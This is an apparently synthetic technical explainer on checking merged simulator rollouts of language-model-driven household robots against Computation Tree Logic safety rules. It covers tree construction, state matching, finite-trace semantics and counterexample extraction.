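# Checking simulated trajectories of embodied AI agents with Computation Tree Logic

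## What does it mean to check an agent's simulated futures against a branching-time logic?

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world. Many current agents use a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in camera images, to choose their next action. Before using such an agent in the physical world, engineers can run it many times in a simulator, join the runs into a tree of possible futures, and have a program check that tree against safety rules. They write the rules in Computation Tree Logic (CTL), a formal language for statements about all possible futures or about at least one of them. CTL is a branching-time logic, meaning it treats time as a tree in which a moment can have several possible next moments.

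Suppose a household robot is asked to heat soup, and a paper towel lies beside the burner. On the first run, the robot moves the towel away, switches the burner on, heats the soup and switches the burner off. On the second run, with the same start and instruction, it switches the burner on while the towel is still there. This can happen without a malfunction because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different plan. The simulator may add some randomness of its own. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the robot will act safely. If it switches the burner on without moving the towel in one run out of five, a single test will miss the problem four times out of five.

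A simulator is a program that maintains a virtual room and computes how each action changes it. A state is a snapshot of that room: where every object is, which switches are on, and where the robot's arm is. One run of the agent from a given start is a rollout, and the recorded sequence of states and actions is its trajectory. Most of a snapshot is irrelevant to any safety rule. The rules are written using atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "the burner is on". The labelling function determines which atomic propositions hold in each state. This is trivial for a switch, but for "the towel is near the burner" someone has to decide what distance counts as near.

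### States, transitions and the tree

The standard mathematical object here is the Kripke structure. *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) defines it with four parts: a finite set of states, the transitions between them (pairs of states where the second can directly follow the first), the starting states, and the labelling function. Its example is an alarm clock with four states: off, on, ringing and snoozed. There is a transition from ringing to snoozed but none from on to snoozed, because an alarm can only be snoozed while it is ringing.

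A toy version of the soup task has six states and three atomic propositions: *on* (the burner is on), *towel* (the towel is beside the burner) and *hot* (the soup is ready).

| State | What holds there | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | towel | s1, s3 |
| s1 | none of the three | s2 |
| s2 | on | s2, s4 |
| s3 | on, towel | s3, s5 |
| s4 | hot | s4 |
| s5 | hot, towel | s5 |

The robot can wait in s2 and s3, so each of these states has a transition to itself. The two final states also have transitions to themselves, because the definition requires every state to have at least one successor. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state has a transition to the next.

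The structure can be unfolded into a tree that starts at s0 and branches at each step to every state that can come next. Below s0 there are two branches, one through s1 and one through s3. Below s2 the tree forks again at every step, because the robot may keep waiting or switch the burner off. The six states produce an infinite tree, in which the same state appears once for each history that leads to it. This is the full tree, which contains every future that the agent and the simulator could produce from the start.

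### What CTL formulas mean

Gunter (2026), in lecture notes for a University of Illinois course, gives a compact grammar for CTL. A formula is the constant *true*, an atomic proposition, a combination of smaller formulas using "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), or one of four temporal forms: AX p, EX p, A[p U q] and E[p U q]. A means "on all paths from here", E means "on some path from here", X means "in the next state" and U means "until". A path satisfies p U q when q holds at some position on it and p holds at every earlier position. If q already holds at the start, p need not hold at all.

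Four further operators are abbreviations. AF p is short for A[true U p], and EF p for E[true U p], where F means "at some point, now or later". AG p is short for ¬EF ¬p, and EG p for ¬AF ¬p, where G means "now and always". The definition of AG means that a checker can test "the bad thing never happens on any path" by searching for a path on which it happens. The property is false if even one such path exists and true otherwise.

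The next table gives each operator with a household example, and its verdict at the start state s0.

| Operator | Meaning | Example | Verdict at s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX p | p holds in every possible next state | AX on: whatever the robot does next, the burner will be on | False; it may move the towel first |
| EX p | p holds in some possible next state | EX on: the burner may be on one step from now | True, through s3 |
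| AG p | p holds in every state of every future | AG ¬(on ∧ towel): the burner is never on beside the towel | False; s3 is such a state |
| EG p | in some future, p holds throughout | EG towel: the towel may stay where it is for good | True: s0, s3, then s5 forever |
| AF p | every future reaches p | AF hot: the soup is bound to get hot | False; the robot may wait forever |
| EF p | some future reaches p | EF hot: the soup can get hot | True |
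| A[p U q] | every future reaches q, with p holding until then | A[¬hot U on]: the soup isn't ready before the burner comes on | True |
| E[p U q] | some future reaches q, with p holding until then | E[towel U hot]: the towel may lie there until the soup is ready | True: s0, s3, s5 |

AF hot fails because the structure permits a path on which the robot looks at the burner forever. No sensible robot would do this, but CTL has no probabilities, so "on all paths" covers every path the structure permits, however unlikely.

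Formulas can also be nested. AG(on → AF ¬on) means that whenever the burner is on, it will inevitably go off again. This fails in the soup structure for the same reason as before. The weaker formula AG EF ¬on means that from every state the robot can get into, there is some way for the burner to end up off. This holds in the soup structure. CTL requires every F, G, X and U to have its own A or E directly in front of it, as every F and G does in these two formulas.

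The main alternative to CTL is Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which has X, F, G and U but lacks A ("all paths") and E ("some path"). An LTL formula is true or false of a single path. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, explain that when engineers apply such a formula to a whole system, they read it as if it began with A, so the system passes if every path does. The two logics therefore agree on a plain prohibition, and G ¬(on ∧ towel) in LTL is equivalent to AG ¬(on ∧ towel) in CTL. The logics differ when a rule mixes "all" with "some". Clarke and colleagues give AG EF start, "the system can always be restarted", as a formula that LTL cannot express, and AG EF ¬on has the same form. Conversely, CTL has no equivalent of the LTL formula F G p, "from some moment on, p holds for good".

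### Invariants and "eventually" rules

An invariant, written AG p in CTL, is a condition that must hold in every state, such as "the burner is never on beside the towel." A single bad state violates it regardless of what the robot does afterwards, so the steps leading up to that state are enough to prove the violation.

A finite recording can't show that a robot broke a rule such as "if the burner is on, it must eventually go off". If the recording stops after two hundred steps with the burner still on, the robot might have switched it off at step 201. Only an endless path on which the burner never goes off would break the rule as written, and no simulator produces an endless path. The tester can change the rule slightly, either by treating the end of the recording as the end of the path or by replacing "off eventually" with a deadline such as "off within ten minutes". A finite recording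 can show that the robot missed a deadline.

Computer scientists call the first kind of rule a safety property ("nothing bad happens") and the second a liveness property ("something good happens"). These names can confuse people who work with robots. Leaving a burner on is a safety problem in the ordinary sense, but the rule that someone must eventually turn it off is a liveness property. The terms "invariant" and "eventually rule" are less confusing.

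### Where CTL and model checking came from

Until the end of the 1970s, people mostly proved programs correct by hand, which did not scale to large programs. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs that run without ending, such as operating systems. In *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1981) mainly wanted to automatically generate the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes from a specification in temporal logic. But they also described an algorithm that decides mechanically whether an existing finite-state program meets a specification, and they already had an experimental version on a DEC 11/70 computer at Harvard.

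The algorithm became the famous part of the 1981 paper. According to CAV's *In Memoriam*, a notice for Emerson from a leading conference on automated verification, the term "model checking" also comes from that paper, "almost as a historic accident". Queille and Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in France. In his part of the 2009 lecture, Emerson describes the early reaction as mostly confusion and disinterest. Chip makers later adopted the method, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for it.

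The early checker EMC returned only a verdict. In 1984 Michael Browne made another checker, MCB, also return a counterexample when an "on all paths" rule failed, meaning a path that shows the failure. It also returned a witness when an "on some path" claim was true. Clarke remarks in the lecture that some people use model checking for the counterexamples alone. This addition matters a great deal for robots because the message "rule 14 failed" is of little use to an engineer, who needs to see the steps that left the burner on beside the towel.

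### Every state, or only the ones that turned up

Model checking in this classical sense is exhaustive. The checker has access to the whole structure, so its verdict covers every path. For the soup task, the rule AG ¬(on ∧ towel) is false, and the path from s0 to s3 is the counterexample. Without the transition from s0 to s3, the same rule would be true. That second verdict is a theorem about the model. It covers infinitely many futures, but the checker needs to examine only a few states because all those futures pass through them.

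Nobody has such a structure for a robot that runs on a language model. The table of six states shows what can follow s0 because someone wrote it down. For a real agent, that information is contained in the model's weights and the simulator's code, in a form that a checker can't search, so the practical way to find out what can follow a state is to run the agent. The tester collects a number of rollouts and joins them along their shared beginnings. The checker then applies the CTL formulas to the resulting merged tree, which is a finite part of the full tree.

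A verdict then covers much less. Suppose that five rollouts of the soup task all begin with the robot moving the towel. The merged tree contains no s3, so the prohibition is true of it, although it is false of the full tree. For the robot that goes straight for the burner one time in five, this will happen in about a third of batches of five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), assuming that the runs are independent. A violation in a rollout is much firmer evidence, because the agent actually broke the prohibition, at least in the simulator.

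This tradeoff is currently common to the whole field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. No approach had all five of the properties the review looked for: soundness (the method never passes an unsafe plan), completeness (it never fails a safe one), scalability, formulas that match what people meant, and an agent that stays useful. Sampling gives up soundness, but it lets the tester examine the agent directly instead of building a model of it that may be wrong.

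The main published system that checks merged rollouts in this way is SENTINEL, by Zhan, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who released a first version in October 2025. It examines an agent at three levels. First, it tests whether the language model can translate a safety requirement from plain English into a correct LTL formula. Second, it checks the agent's high-level plan against LTL formulas before the agent moves. Third, it runs the agent in a simulator, merges the resulting trajectories into a tree, and checks the tree with CTL. The team used two household simulators, VirtualHome and AI2-THOR, and describes the system as detecting violations, not formally guaranteeing safety. The third level is the subject here. An agent can pass the first two levels and still fail the third, because a plan like "put the kettle on the stove" doesn't specify what the kettle passes on the way or what it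 ends up next to.

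## How are separate rollouts merged into one tree?

Running an agent several times from the same start produces a list of trajectories, but a CTL checker needs a tree. To build one, testers usually let the rollouts share nodes for as long as their states match, then start a new branch at the first state that differs. This structure is called a prefix tree, or trie. In a trie of words, for example, "stove" and "stone" share the nodes for s, t and o, then branch at the fourth letter.

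The procedure takes the rollouts one at a time:

1. Check that every rollout begins in the same state, and make that state the root.
2. Starting at the root, compare the rollout's next state with the children of the current node.
3. If a child matches, move to it. If no child matches, add one and move there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rollout ends, then go back to the root with the next rollout.

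Four short rollouts of a kitchen task show the result. They use two atomic propositions, *on* (the stove is on) and *near* (a piece of paper is near the stove). Curly brackets list the propositions that hold in a state, so {} means the stove is off and the paper is not near it.

| Rollout | Recorded states | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | {near}, {}, {on}, {} | Moved the paper, switched the stove on, switched it off |
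| R2 | {near}, {}, {on} | Moved the paper, switched the stove on |
| R3 | {near}, {on, near}, {near} | Switched the stove on beside the paper, switched it off |
| R4 | {near}, {}, {} | Moved the paper, then left the stove alone |

The merged tree looks like this:

```
n0 {near}
├── n1 {}
│   ├── n2 {on}          R2 ends here
│   │   └── n3 {}        R1 ends here
│   └── n6 {}            R4 ends here
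└── n4 {on, near}
    └── n5 {near}        R3 ends here
```

R1 goes in first and creates nodes n0 to n3. Every state of R2 matches an existing node, so R2 adds no nodes. R3 shares only the root with the existing tree and adds n4 and n5. R4 follows R1 as far as n1 and adds n6. The thirteen recorded states in the four rollouts merge into a tree of seven nodes.

### Marking where a rollout stopped

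R2 ended with the stove on, but the tree doesn't show this without the notes on the right. R2's last node, n2, has a child, so it looks like a step on the way to switching the stove off. The only nodes without children are n3, n5 and n6, and the stove is off in all three, so a reader would conclude from the tree alone that every run ended with the stove off.

The tester can prevent this by putting an end marker on n2, either as a flag on the node or as an extra child that means "a rollout stopped here". The marker makes no difference for a prohibition, because n2 is in the tree either way, but it matters for a rule such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually go off", because R2 is the only rollout that left the stove on.

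Recording why each rollout stopped is also useful, because an agent that declares the task finished while the stove is on has made a mistake, whereas one that ran out of allowed steps might have been about to switch it off.

In *SENTINEL*'s pseudocode, a run ends at a node with no children. A function named BuildTree merges the runs, but the paper doesn't define it. Unless BuildTree also marks where each run ends, a checker that follows the pseudocode would treat n2 as an intermediate state.

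A bare tree also loses the number of rollouts that passed through each node, such as the three of four that went through n1. CTL doesn't use these counts, but estimating how often the agent does something requires them.

### When do two states count as the same?

The shape of the tree depends on how step 2 of the procedure compares states. *SENTINEL* gives no test for whether two states are equal, but there are three obvious candidates.

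The strictest way to match states across rollouts is to compare the complete simulator state, including every decimal of every position. This is safe but usually merges very little. If a cup stands a thousandth of a millimetre further left in the second run, the two states differ and the rollouts split, even though the robot did the same thing in both. In the worst case, every rollout becomes a separate branch from the root.

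A second option is to ignore small differences. Suppose the tester treats two positions as equal if they are within 1 cm of each other, and three runs leave the cup at 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6 cm. The middle position matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. If the run at 10.8 cm goes in first, the tree gets one node. If the run at 10.0 cm goes in first, it gets two. Rounding every position to the nearest centimetre makes the order irrelevant, but it puts 10.4 and 10.6 cm in different nodes and 9.6 and 10.4 cm in the same one. Rounding can also hide a difference that matters to a rule. If "near" means closer than 50 cm, papers at 49.6 and 50.4 cm both round to 50, yet only the first is near. The tester therefore has to compare the labels as well as the rounded positions.

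The loosest option, used in the kitchen example, is to compare only the labels, meaning the atomic propositions that hold in each state. This merges the most and ignores everything the rules don't mention.

How rollouts can be merged depends heavily on what the simulator records. *Safety-Assured Autonomy of Learning-Enabled Embodied AI Agents* (Yang, 2025), a master's thesis from the same Northwestern group as SENTINEL, includes part of a trajectory from VirtualHome. Each state lists objects with their conditions (the oven is off, closed, clean and plugged in) and the relations between them (the sauce pan is inside the kitchen cabinet). The printed states contain no coordinates. When the character walks from the home office to the dining room, only one entry changes. States in this form can be compared for an exact match, so no tolerance is needed, but they don't distinguish a pan at the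 edge of a worktop from one in the middle.

Yang also illustrates the merging with a small tree. Two runs share their first two states, in which the character walks to the dining room. The character then opens a cabinet in one run and picks up a knife in the other, which breaks a rule against holding the knife. The arrows in this tree are labeled with the names of the actions. A tester could compare those names instead of the states, but only if the same actions always have the same effect.

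The recording interval also affects the tree. Suppose a fifth rollout repeats R1 except that the robot pauses for one step at the beginning: {near}, {near}, {}, {on}, {}. It splits from R1 at the second state and never rejoins it, because branches of a tree cannot rejoin. The tester could remove the pause by deleting repeated labels before merging, but R4 would then shrink to {near}, {} and match the beginning of R1, so the original tree would lose n6. The operator X, "in the next state", would also no longer mean "one recorded step later".

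### Why runs from the same start diverge

Either the model chooses different actions, or the simulator produces different results from the same actions.

The language model is the intended source of differences between rollouts. *SENTINEL* runs five trials per task in its trajectory tests. According to its pseudocode, the model breaks the task into subgoals once, then writes a separate list of actions for each rollout from those same subgoals. As written, this procedure produces a tree of different ways to carry out one plan, with no branch for riskier subgoals the model might have chosen on another call.

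The simulator is a less obvious source of variation. Many simulators run on game engines, whose designers prioritize smooth motion over exact repetition. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured the variation between runs in CARLA, a driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine. They ran six scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, so no AI model was making choices. The team also loaded the processors with other work, up to about 95% of capacity.

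In the worst scene, where a car hits a pedestrian, the recorded positions had a standard deviation of up to 59 cm. The team had set 1 cm as the limit for useful testing. All six scenes stayed within that limit once the team discarded everything after a collision and every run with a load above 75%. In scenes with only pedestrians, the deviation was less than a billionth of a millimetre, which is too small to matter in practice, but an exact comparison would still fail to match the states.

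Chance and colleagues discuss several possible causes. A game engine runs threads in parallel, and the order in which they finish can depend on what else the computer is doing. Some engines also vary the length of a physics step according to how long the previous frame took to draw. The researchers reject the popular explanation that the rounding of decimal numbers is responsible, because rounding errors are the same every time as long as the program, the hardware and the order of the calculations stay the same.

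Another possible cause is route planning. CARLA's pedestrians use A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and some versions of A* can choose differently between two equally good routes. SENTINEL's agents also use an A* planner to move around the simulator AI2-THOR. If two routes around a table are equally short, the planner's choice could determine whether the robot carries a lit candle past the curtains. A planner that always resolves ties the same way avoids this variation.

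These measurements come from one driving simulator on one computer. VirtualHome runs on a different engine, Unity, so the numbers don't apply to it. But the test is easy to repeat in any simulator by executing the same list of actions many times and checking whether the recorded states differ. Many runs are needed because differences can be rare. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a batch of five runs would include an odd one only about 1.5% of the time. Running many copies of a simulator on one machine to save time is also risky, because it creates the kind of heavy load that made CARLA less repeatable, and a branch caused only by that load shouldn't count as one of the agent's decisions.

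### Joining equal states into a graph

In the tree, n1, n3 and n6 all have the label {}, and n0 and n5 both have {near}. A tester could go further and join all nodes with equal labels, however the robot got there. The four rollouts then fit into four nodes:

| Node | What can come next |
|---|---|
| {near} | {}, {on, near} |
| {} | {}, {on} |
| {on} | {} |
| {on, near} | {near} |

This is a graph with loops. It is smaller than the tree and doesn't grow when the robot repeats itself. Every node has a successor, so the graph is a proper Kripke structure and an ordinary CTL model checker can process it.

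However, the graph contains paths that no rollout took. One of them is {near}, {on, near}, {near}, {}, which begins with all of R3 and then continues like R1. In this path, the robot switches the stove on beside the paper, switches it off, and then moves the paper away. In the only rollout where the robot switched the stove on beside the paper, the paper was still there at the end. The graph allows five four-state paths from the start, but the tester recorded only one of them, R1.

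Recombined paths can count wrongly against a rule or in its favor. A rule against switching the stove on a second time would fail in the graph because of the path {near}, {}, {on}, {}, {on}, although no rollout broke it. A rule that the robot must always be able to get the paper away from the stove would get support from a recovery that no rollout contains. A plain prohibition gives the same result in the tree and the graph, since both contain the same four sets of labels.

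A recombined path can be valid. If two states are equal in every respect that influences the future, whatever can follow one can follow the other, and joining them reveals possibilities that the sample missed. The six-state soup structure in the previous section had this property because someone wrote down exactly what could follow each state. States that share a label in recordings rarely have it. For example, the first and last states of R3 are both labeled {near}, but the stove is cold in the first and was on a moment before the last.

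### What the recorded state leaves out

Two states can look equal in the recording and still have different futures, because the recording omits something that influences what happens next. This hidden-state problem affects the tree of shared beginnings less than it affects the graph. Every path from the root of the tree is a sequence of labels that some rollout produced, so the tree contains no invented histories. It can still contain invented choices, because a branching point may merge states that look equal but have different possible futures.

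Suppose in R1 the robot puts the paper in a drawer, while in R4 it keeps holding the paper at a distance from the stove. Both rollouts pass through n1, because neither proposition describes the robot's hand. In the tree, the robot can then either switch the stove on or leave it off. But in R4 it may have been unable to switch the stove on, because its hand was full.

Adding "the robot's hand is free" to the compared state would fix this case, but the agent's intentions are harder to deal with. *SENTINEL* tests two kinds of agent in AI2-THOR. The text-only agents receive a list of objects and coordinates and write out the whole sequence of actions, which the simulator then executes in order. The vision-language agents receive a new camera image after each step and then choose the next action.

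For a text-only agent, the branch at n1 is misleading. R1 and R4 split there, but the model had already written "switch the stove on" into one action list and left it out of the other before the robot moved. If the simulator is repeatable, the choice happened at the root, and each rollout had only one possible future after that. A tree that treated the remaining action list as part of the state would split into four branches at the root and nowhere later, with ten nodes instead of seven. A statement like "from here the robot may or may not switch the stove on" is true at n1 in the seven-node tree but nowhere after the root in the ten-node tree.

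For a vision-language agent, a branch at n1 can be a real choice, though not a completely free one, because these agents also start with a list of subgoals. SENTINEL's example prompt for washing a mug lists eighteen before the first action. The prompt also includes the actions taken so far. If the robot tried and failed to open a drawer in only one of two runs, the model gets different prompts and may choose differently, even if the room is in the same condition in both.

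Language models normally retain nothing between calls except what the prompt repeats. A tester who compares the full prompts as well as the rooms therefore covers most of the agent's hidden state, provided that the model and its settings stay the same. But far fewer states then match, especially when the prompt contains a camera image, which changes whenever the robot stands in a slightly different place, so it makes sense to merge by labels but keep the full state and prompt for each rollout. When a verdict depends on a branch at some node, the tester can then check whether the rollouts that meet there were really in the same situation.

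### Restarting from the middle of a run

The tester can avoid the comparison by creating the branches deliberately, which is called forking. The tester saves the simulator's state in the middle of a run, lets the agent continue, then restores that state and lets the agent continue again. The continuations therefore share a starting point.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, did this with agents that operate desktop software. At each step the agent proposed three possible actions. The team saved the virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), tried each action for up to three steps ahead, and reset the machine before each attempt. The same model, prompted to act as a judge, then used real screenshots of the outcomes to pick an action. In completed tasks, fewer than 1% of the states reached differed from what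 later happened in the live run, and the differences were mostly distracting changes to web pages, such as different adverts.

A kitchen simulator would have to save the positions of objects, their speeds, timers, temperatures and the state of the random number generator, because all of these influence what happens next. The tester also has to restore the agent's prompt history. If the simulator has no save function, the tester can replay the recorded actions from the start to get back to the same point. This works only if the same actions produce the same results each time.

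Forking is most useful for situations that the agent rarely gets into. Only R3 reached n5, where the paper lies beside a stove that was just on. If one rollout in four gets there, observing twenty continuations takes about eighty fresh rollouts, or twenty restarts from one saved state. The tester has to count the restarts separately from the ordinary rollouts. Otherwise the tree would make it look as if the agent nearly always switches the stove on beside the paper, when it did so in one of four runs.

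Forking also works better for agents that choose actions step by step. If the tester restarts a text-only agent at n5 with its original action list, the robot's next attempts are already fixed, so the continuations can differ only through the simulator. If the tester asks the model for a new list at n5, the continuations will vary more, but they describe an agent that replans mid-task, which the original agent never does.

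## How is a formula evaluated on a finite tree?

A checker can work out whether a CTL formula holds at a node from the node's own label and the results for its children. For example, "the stove is never on beside the paper" holds from a node onwards if it holds in that node and also from every child onwards. Three equations express this idea for "always", "eventually" and "until":

- AG p = p ∧ AX AG p
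- AF p = p ∨ AX AF p
- A[p U q] = q ∨ (p ∧ AX A[p U q])

The formula on the left appears again on the right, but inside an AX, so a program that follows the equations moves down one level of the tree each time. On a finite tree, it eventually reaches a leaf, a node without children. There is then no next state for AX to apply to, and the programmer has to decide what the program should return.

The appendix of *SENTINEL* gives a procedure for each of the four operators. *SENTINEL* writes its safety rules in LTL and then converts them to CTL, so G(on → F off) becomes AG(on → AF off).

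| Operator | Result at a node with children | Result at a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| AX p | True if p holds at every child | False, whatever p is |
| AG p | False if p fails at the node; otherwise true if AG p is true at every child | True if p holds there |
| AF p | True if p holds at the node; otherwise true if AF p is true at every child | False unless p holds there |
| A[p U q] | True if q holds at the node; false if neither p nor q does; otherwise true if A[p U q] is true at every child | False unless q holds there |

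Each procedure stops at the first child that returns false, because one bad path is enough to refute a claim about all paths.

### Why a leaf needs a convention

Standard CTL doesn't cover leaves. The lecture slides *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) define it only for systems in which every state has a successor. The soup structure met this requirement because its final states looped back to themselves, but the last state of a recorded run has no successor.

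A tester could add the same kind of loop to every leaf, which assumes that the room stays in its last recorded state. At a leaf with a loop, AG p and AF p are both true exactly when p holds there, and A[p U q] is true exactly when q holds there. These values match the table, so SENTINEL's procedures already treat the last state as permanent for three of the four operators. The exception is AX p, which would be true at a looped leaf where p holds, because the next state would be a copy of the current one, but SENTINEL's procedure returns false.

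This causes a problem for rules of the form "if the stove is on, then q in the next state". One of SENTINEL's rules requires a saucepan to be on the stove in the state after the stove is on. The last state of a run has no next state, so any run that ends with the stove on fails this rule, even if the pan is on it. The rule therefore implicitly requires the agent to switch the stove off before the run ends. SENTINEL already has a separate rule for that, so leaving the stove on breaks two rules.

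For other rules, false is the sensible answer. SENTINEL also gives the example of a rule that a robot must put the knife down right after cutting. If the recording ends with the cut, the robot never put the knife down, and the tester probably wants to know.

### Strong and weak "next"

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies the same problem for single runs, or "traces", that have a last state. LTL on such runs is called LTLf, with f for finite. Its standard next operator, the strong next, makes "next p" true at position i only if i comes before the last position and p holds at position i + 1. The weak next differs only at the last position, where it is always true. *LeanLTL* (2025), which combines several versions of LTL in one framework, states that weak next p is equivalent to "strong next p, or not strong next *true*". Since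 *true* holds in every state, "strong next *true*" fails only at the end of the run.

In ordinary LTL, the two operators are the same because there is always a next state. On finite runs they differ, and they are easy to confuse because the notation varies. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) uses a plain X for the strong next, while *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) uses a plain X for the weak next and X[!] for the strong one. A tester who copies a rule from one format to the other without changing the symbol can get the opposite verdict when the run ends at the state where X is evaluated.

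SENTINEL's AX is a strong next for trees, because it is true only if there is at least one next state and p holds in every next state. A weak AX would also return true at a leaf. The better choice depends on the rule. If the robot must do something in the next step, as with the knife, strong next catches a run that ends too early. Weak next is better for rules that forbid something in the next step, because a run that has ended can't break them. A checker could also return "unknown" at a leaf, which is more accurate when the recording ended only because the robot ran out of steps.

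"Until" has a similar problem. Another SENTINEL rule, G(unplugged → (off U plugged in)), requires an unplugged appliance to stay off until someone plugs it in again. Because U requires the second condition to happen eventually, a robot that unplugs the toaster and leaves it unplugged breaks the rule, even though this is safe. The intended operator was probably "weak until", which is also true if the first condition continues to hold and the second never happens. The programmer can turn the A[p U q] procedure into a weak until by changing only its last return value, so that it returns true at a leaf where p still holds.

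### What "eventually" means when a run ends

De Giacomo and Vardi also show that some familiar formulas lose their usual meaning on finite runs. On an infinite run, G F p means that p holds infinitely often, while F G p means that p always holds from some moment on. On a finite run, both mean that p holds in the last state.

A rule like G(p → F q), "whenever p holds, q holds then or later", is still meaningful on a finite run. But in the most common household rule, q is the opposite of p, so the result depends only on the last state. For example, "If the stove is on, it must eventually go off" becomes G(on → F ¬on). If the stove is off in the last state, every earlier moment with the stove on is followed by a moment with it off, and the rule is true. If the stove is on in the last state, there is no later state in which it could be off, and the rule is false. A robot that leaves an empty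 pan on a hot stove for 199 of 200 recorded steps therefore passes if it turns the stove off at step 200.

The same happens in a finite tree with loops at the leaves, where AG(on → AF ¬on) is true if and only if the stove is off at the end of every run. The weaker formula AG EF ¬on, "there is always some way for the stove to end up off", is true under the same condition, because the only state reachable from a leaf is the leaf itself.

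To limit how long the stove is on, a CTL formula can count steps. For example, AG(on → AX(¬on ∨ AX ¬on)) means that whenever the stove is on, it must be off at least once within the next two steps. The formula counts recorded states rather than time, and one step might be turning a switch while another is crossing the house. SENTINEL leaves out rules with real time limits on the grounds that current household simulators don't model the passage of time accurately enough.

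On a finite run, a task's goal can conflict with a safety constraint, as in one of SENTINEL's example prompts. The task is to cook some food in VirtualHome, and the run must end with the oven switched on and a saucepan on top of it. A safety constraint in the same prompt says that if the oven is on, it must eventually be off. If both are taken literally, no finite run can satisfy them, because the oven has to be on in the last state. Most plans by the stronger models still counted as both successful and safe in the VirtualHome tests, so either few tasks have this conflict or the checker applied a more lenient reading.

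### Two rules on the kitchen tree

As an example, we evaluate two rules on the four kitchen rollouts from the previous section. The first is the prohibition AG ¬(on ∧ near), and the second is the "eventually" rule AG(on → AF ¬on). For each rule, the table gives the value of the part after AG at each node. The whole rule is true if its column contains no "false".

| Node | Label | Children | ¬(on ∧ near) | on → AF ¬on, without end markers | on → AF ¬on, with end markers |
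|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n0 | near | n1, n4 | true | true | true |
| n1 | none | n2, n6 | true | true | true |
| n2 | on | n3 | true | true | **false** |
| n3 | none | none | true | true | true |
| n4 | on, near | n5 | **false** | true | true |
| n5 | near | none | true | true | true |
| n6 | none | none | true | true | true |

For the first rule, the AG procedure starts at n0, where the stove is off. It then goes down the first branch as far as n3, comes back up to check n6, and finds no problem. At n4, the stove is on beside the paper, so the procedure returns false at n4 and then at n0, without checking n5. Only R3 passes through n4, so R3 is the rollout that broke the rule.

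The second rule's result depends on the end markers. The stove is on at n2, so the checker evaluates AF ¬on there. Without markers, the only child of n2 is n3, where the stove is off, so AF ¬on is true and the rule passes. But R2 stopped at n2 with the stove on. With a marker, the checker treats n2 as both an intermediate state of R1 and the final state of R2, so AF ¬on is false there and the rule fails.

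If the tester marks the end of R2 with an extra child of n2, that child must have the same label as n2. With an empty label, it would look like a state in which the stove is off, and the checker would pass the rule again. A flag on n2 avoids this mistake, but the programmer must then change the leaf test in each procedure from "this node has no children" to "a rollout ended here". A node like n2 needs both checks, one for the rollout that ended and one for the rollout that continued.

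### Extracting a counterexample

SENTINEL's pseudocode calls a function named ExtractCounterexample when a rule fails, but the appendix doesn't define it. Finding a counterexample in a tree is fairly easy, because only one path leads from the root to any node. If every node stores its parent, the program can start at the node where the check failed and follow the parents back to the root. For the first kitchen rule, this gives n4 and then n0, so the counterexample is the path n0, n4, in which the robot started with the paper near the stove and switched the stove on.

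What the counterexample has to contain depends on the operator:

- For AG p, it is the path to a node where p fails.
- For AX p, it is one step to a child where p fails. With the strong next, it can also be the fact that the run ended.
- For AF p, it is a path all the way to the end of a run, with p false in every state.
- For A[p U q], it is a path to a node where neither p nor q holds, or a path to the end of a run on which q never held.

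A nested rule needs a combination of these. The counterexample for AG(on → AF ¬on) is a path to a state where the stove is on, followed by a path from there to the end of a run, with the stove on throughout. In the kitchen tree, this is n0, n1, n2 and the end marker of R2. The engineer needs the marker to understand the violation, because R1 passed through the same three nodes without breaking the rule.

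Each node should also store the ID numbers of the rollouts that passed through it. The labels show only that the stove was on beside some paper, but a reader can use an ID number to find the full recording, which includes the robot's actions and the positions of the objects.

The search order affects which counterexample the engineer sees. The printed procedures search depth first and return the first violation they find, which may come after hundreds of harmless steps. A breadth-first search checks all nodes at one level before moving to the next, so for an AG rule it finds a violation the fewest steps from the root. SENTINEL's pseudocode also stops at the first rule that fails. This is enough to decide whether the whole tree passes, but an engineer who wants to fix several problems at once would want it to check the remaining rules.

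### What a check costs

Checking a formula takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the length of the formula. AG(on → AF ¬on) has five parts: *on*, ¬on, AF ¬on, the implication and the whole formula. The kitchen tree has seven nodes, so the checker computes at most 35 values.

This estimate holds only if the checker stores its results. It can start at the leaves, store the value of each part of the formula at each node, and use the children's values to work out their parent's. SENTINEL's main text describes such a "bottom-up" evaluation, but the procedures in its appendix start at the root and store nothing. The difference is small for a rule with only one temporal operator, but it can be large for nested rules. Suppose the stove is on for the first 199 states of a 200-state run and off in the last. Without stored results, the AG procedure starts a new AF search at each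 of the 199 states, and each search continues to the end of the run. That takes about 20,000 node visits, compared with a few hundred if results are stored.

The size of the tree is also limited. If the tester merges n rollouts of L steps each, the tree has at most 1 + nL nodes, because all rollouts share the root and each adds at most L new nodes. Five rollouts of 200 steps produce at most 1,001 nodes. The four kitchen rollouts have nine steps in total, so the limit is ten nodes, but they share some early steps, so the tree has only seven. The computation needed for checking therefore depends on how many runs the tester recorded and is unaffected by unrecorded futures.

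### How much time the merged tree saved

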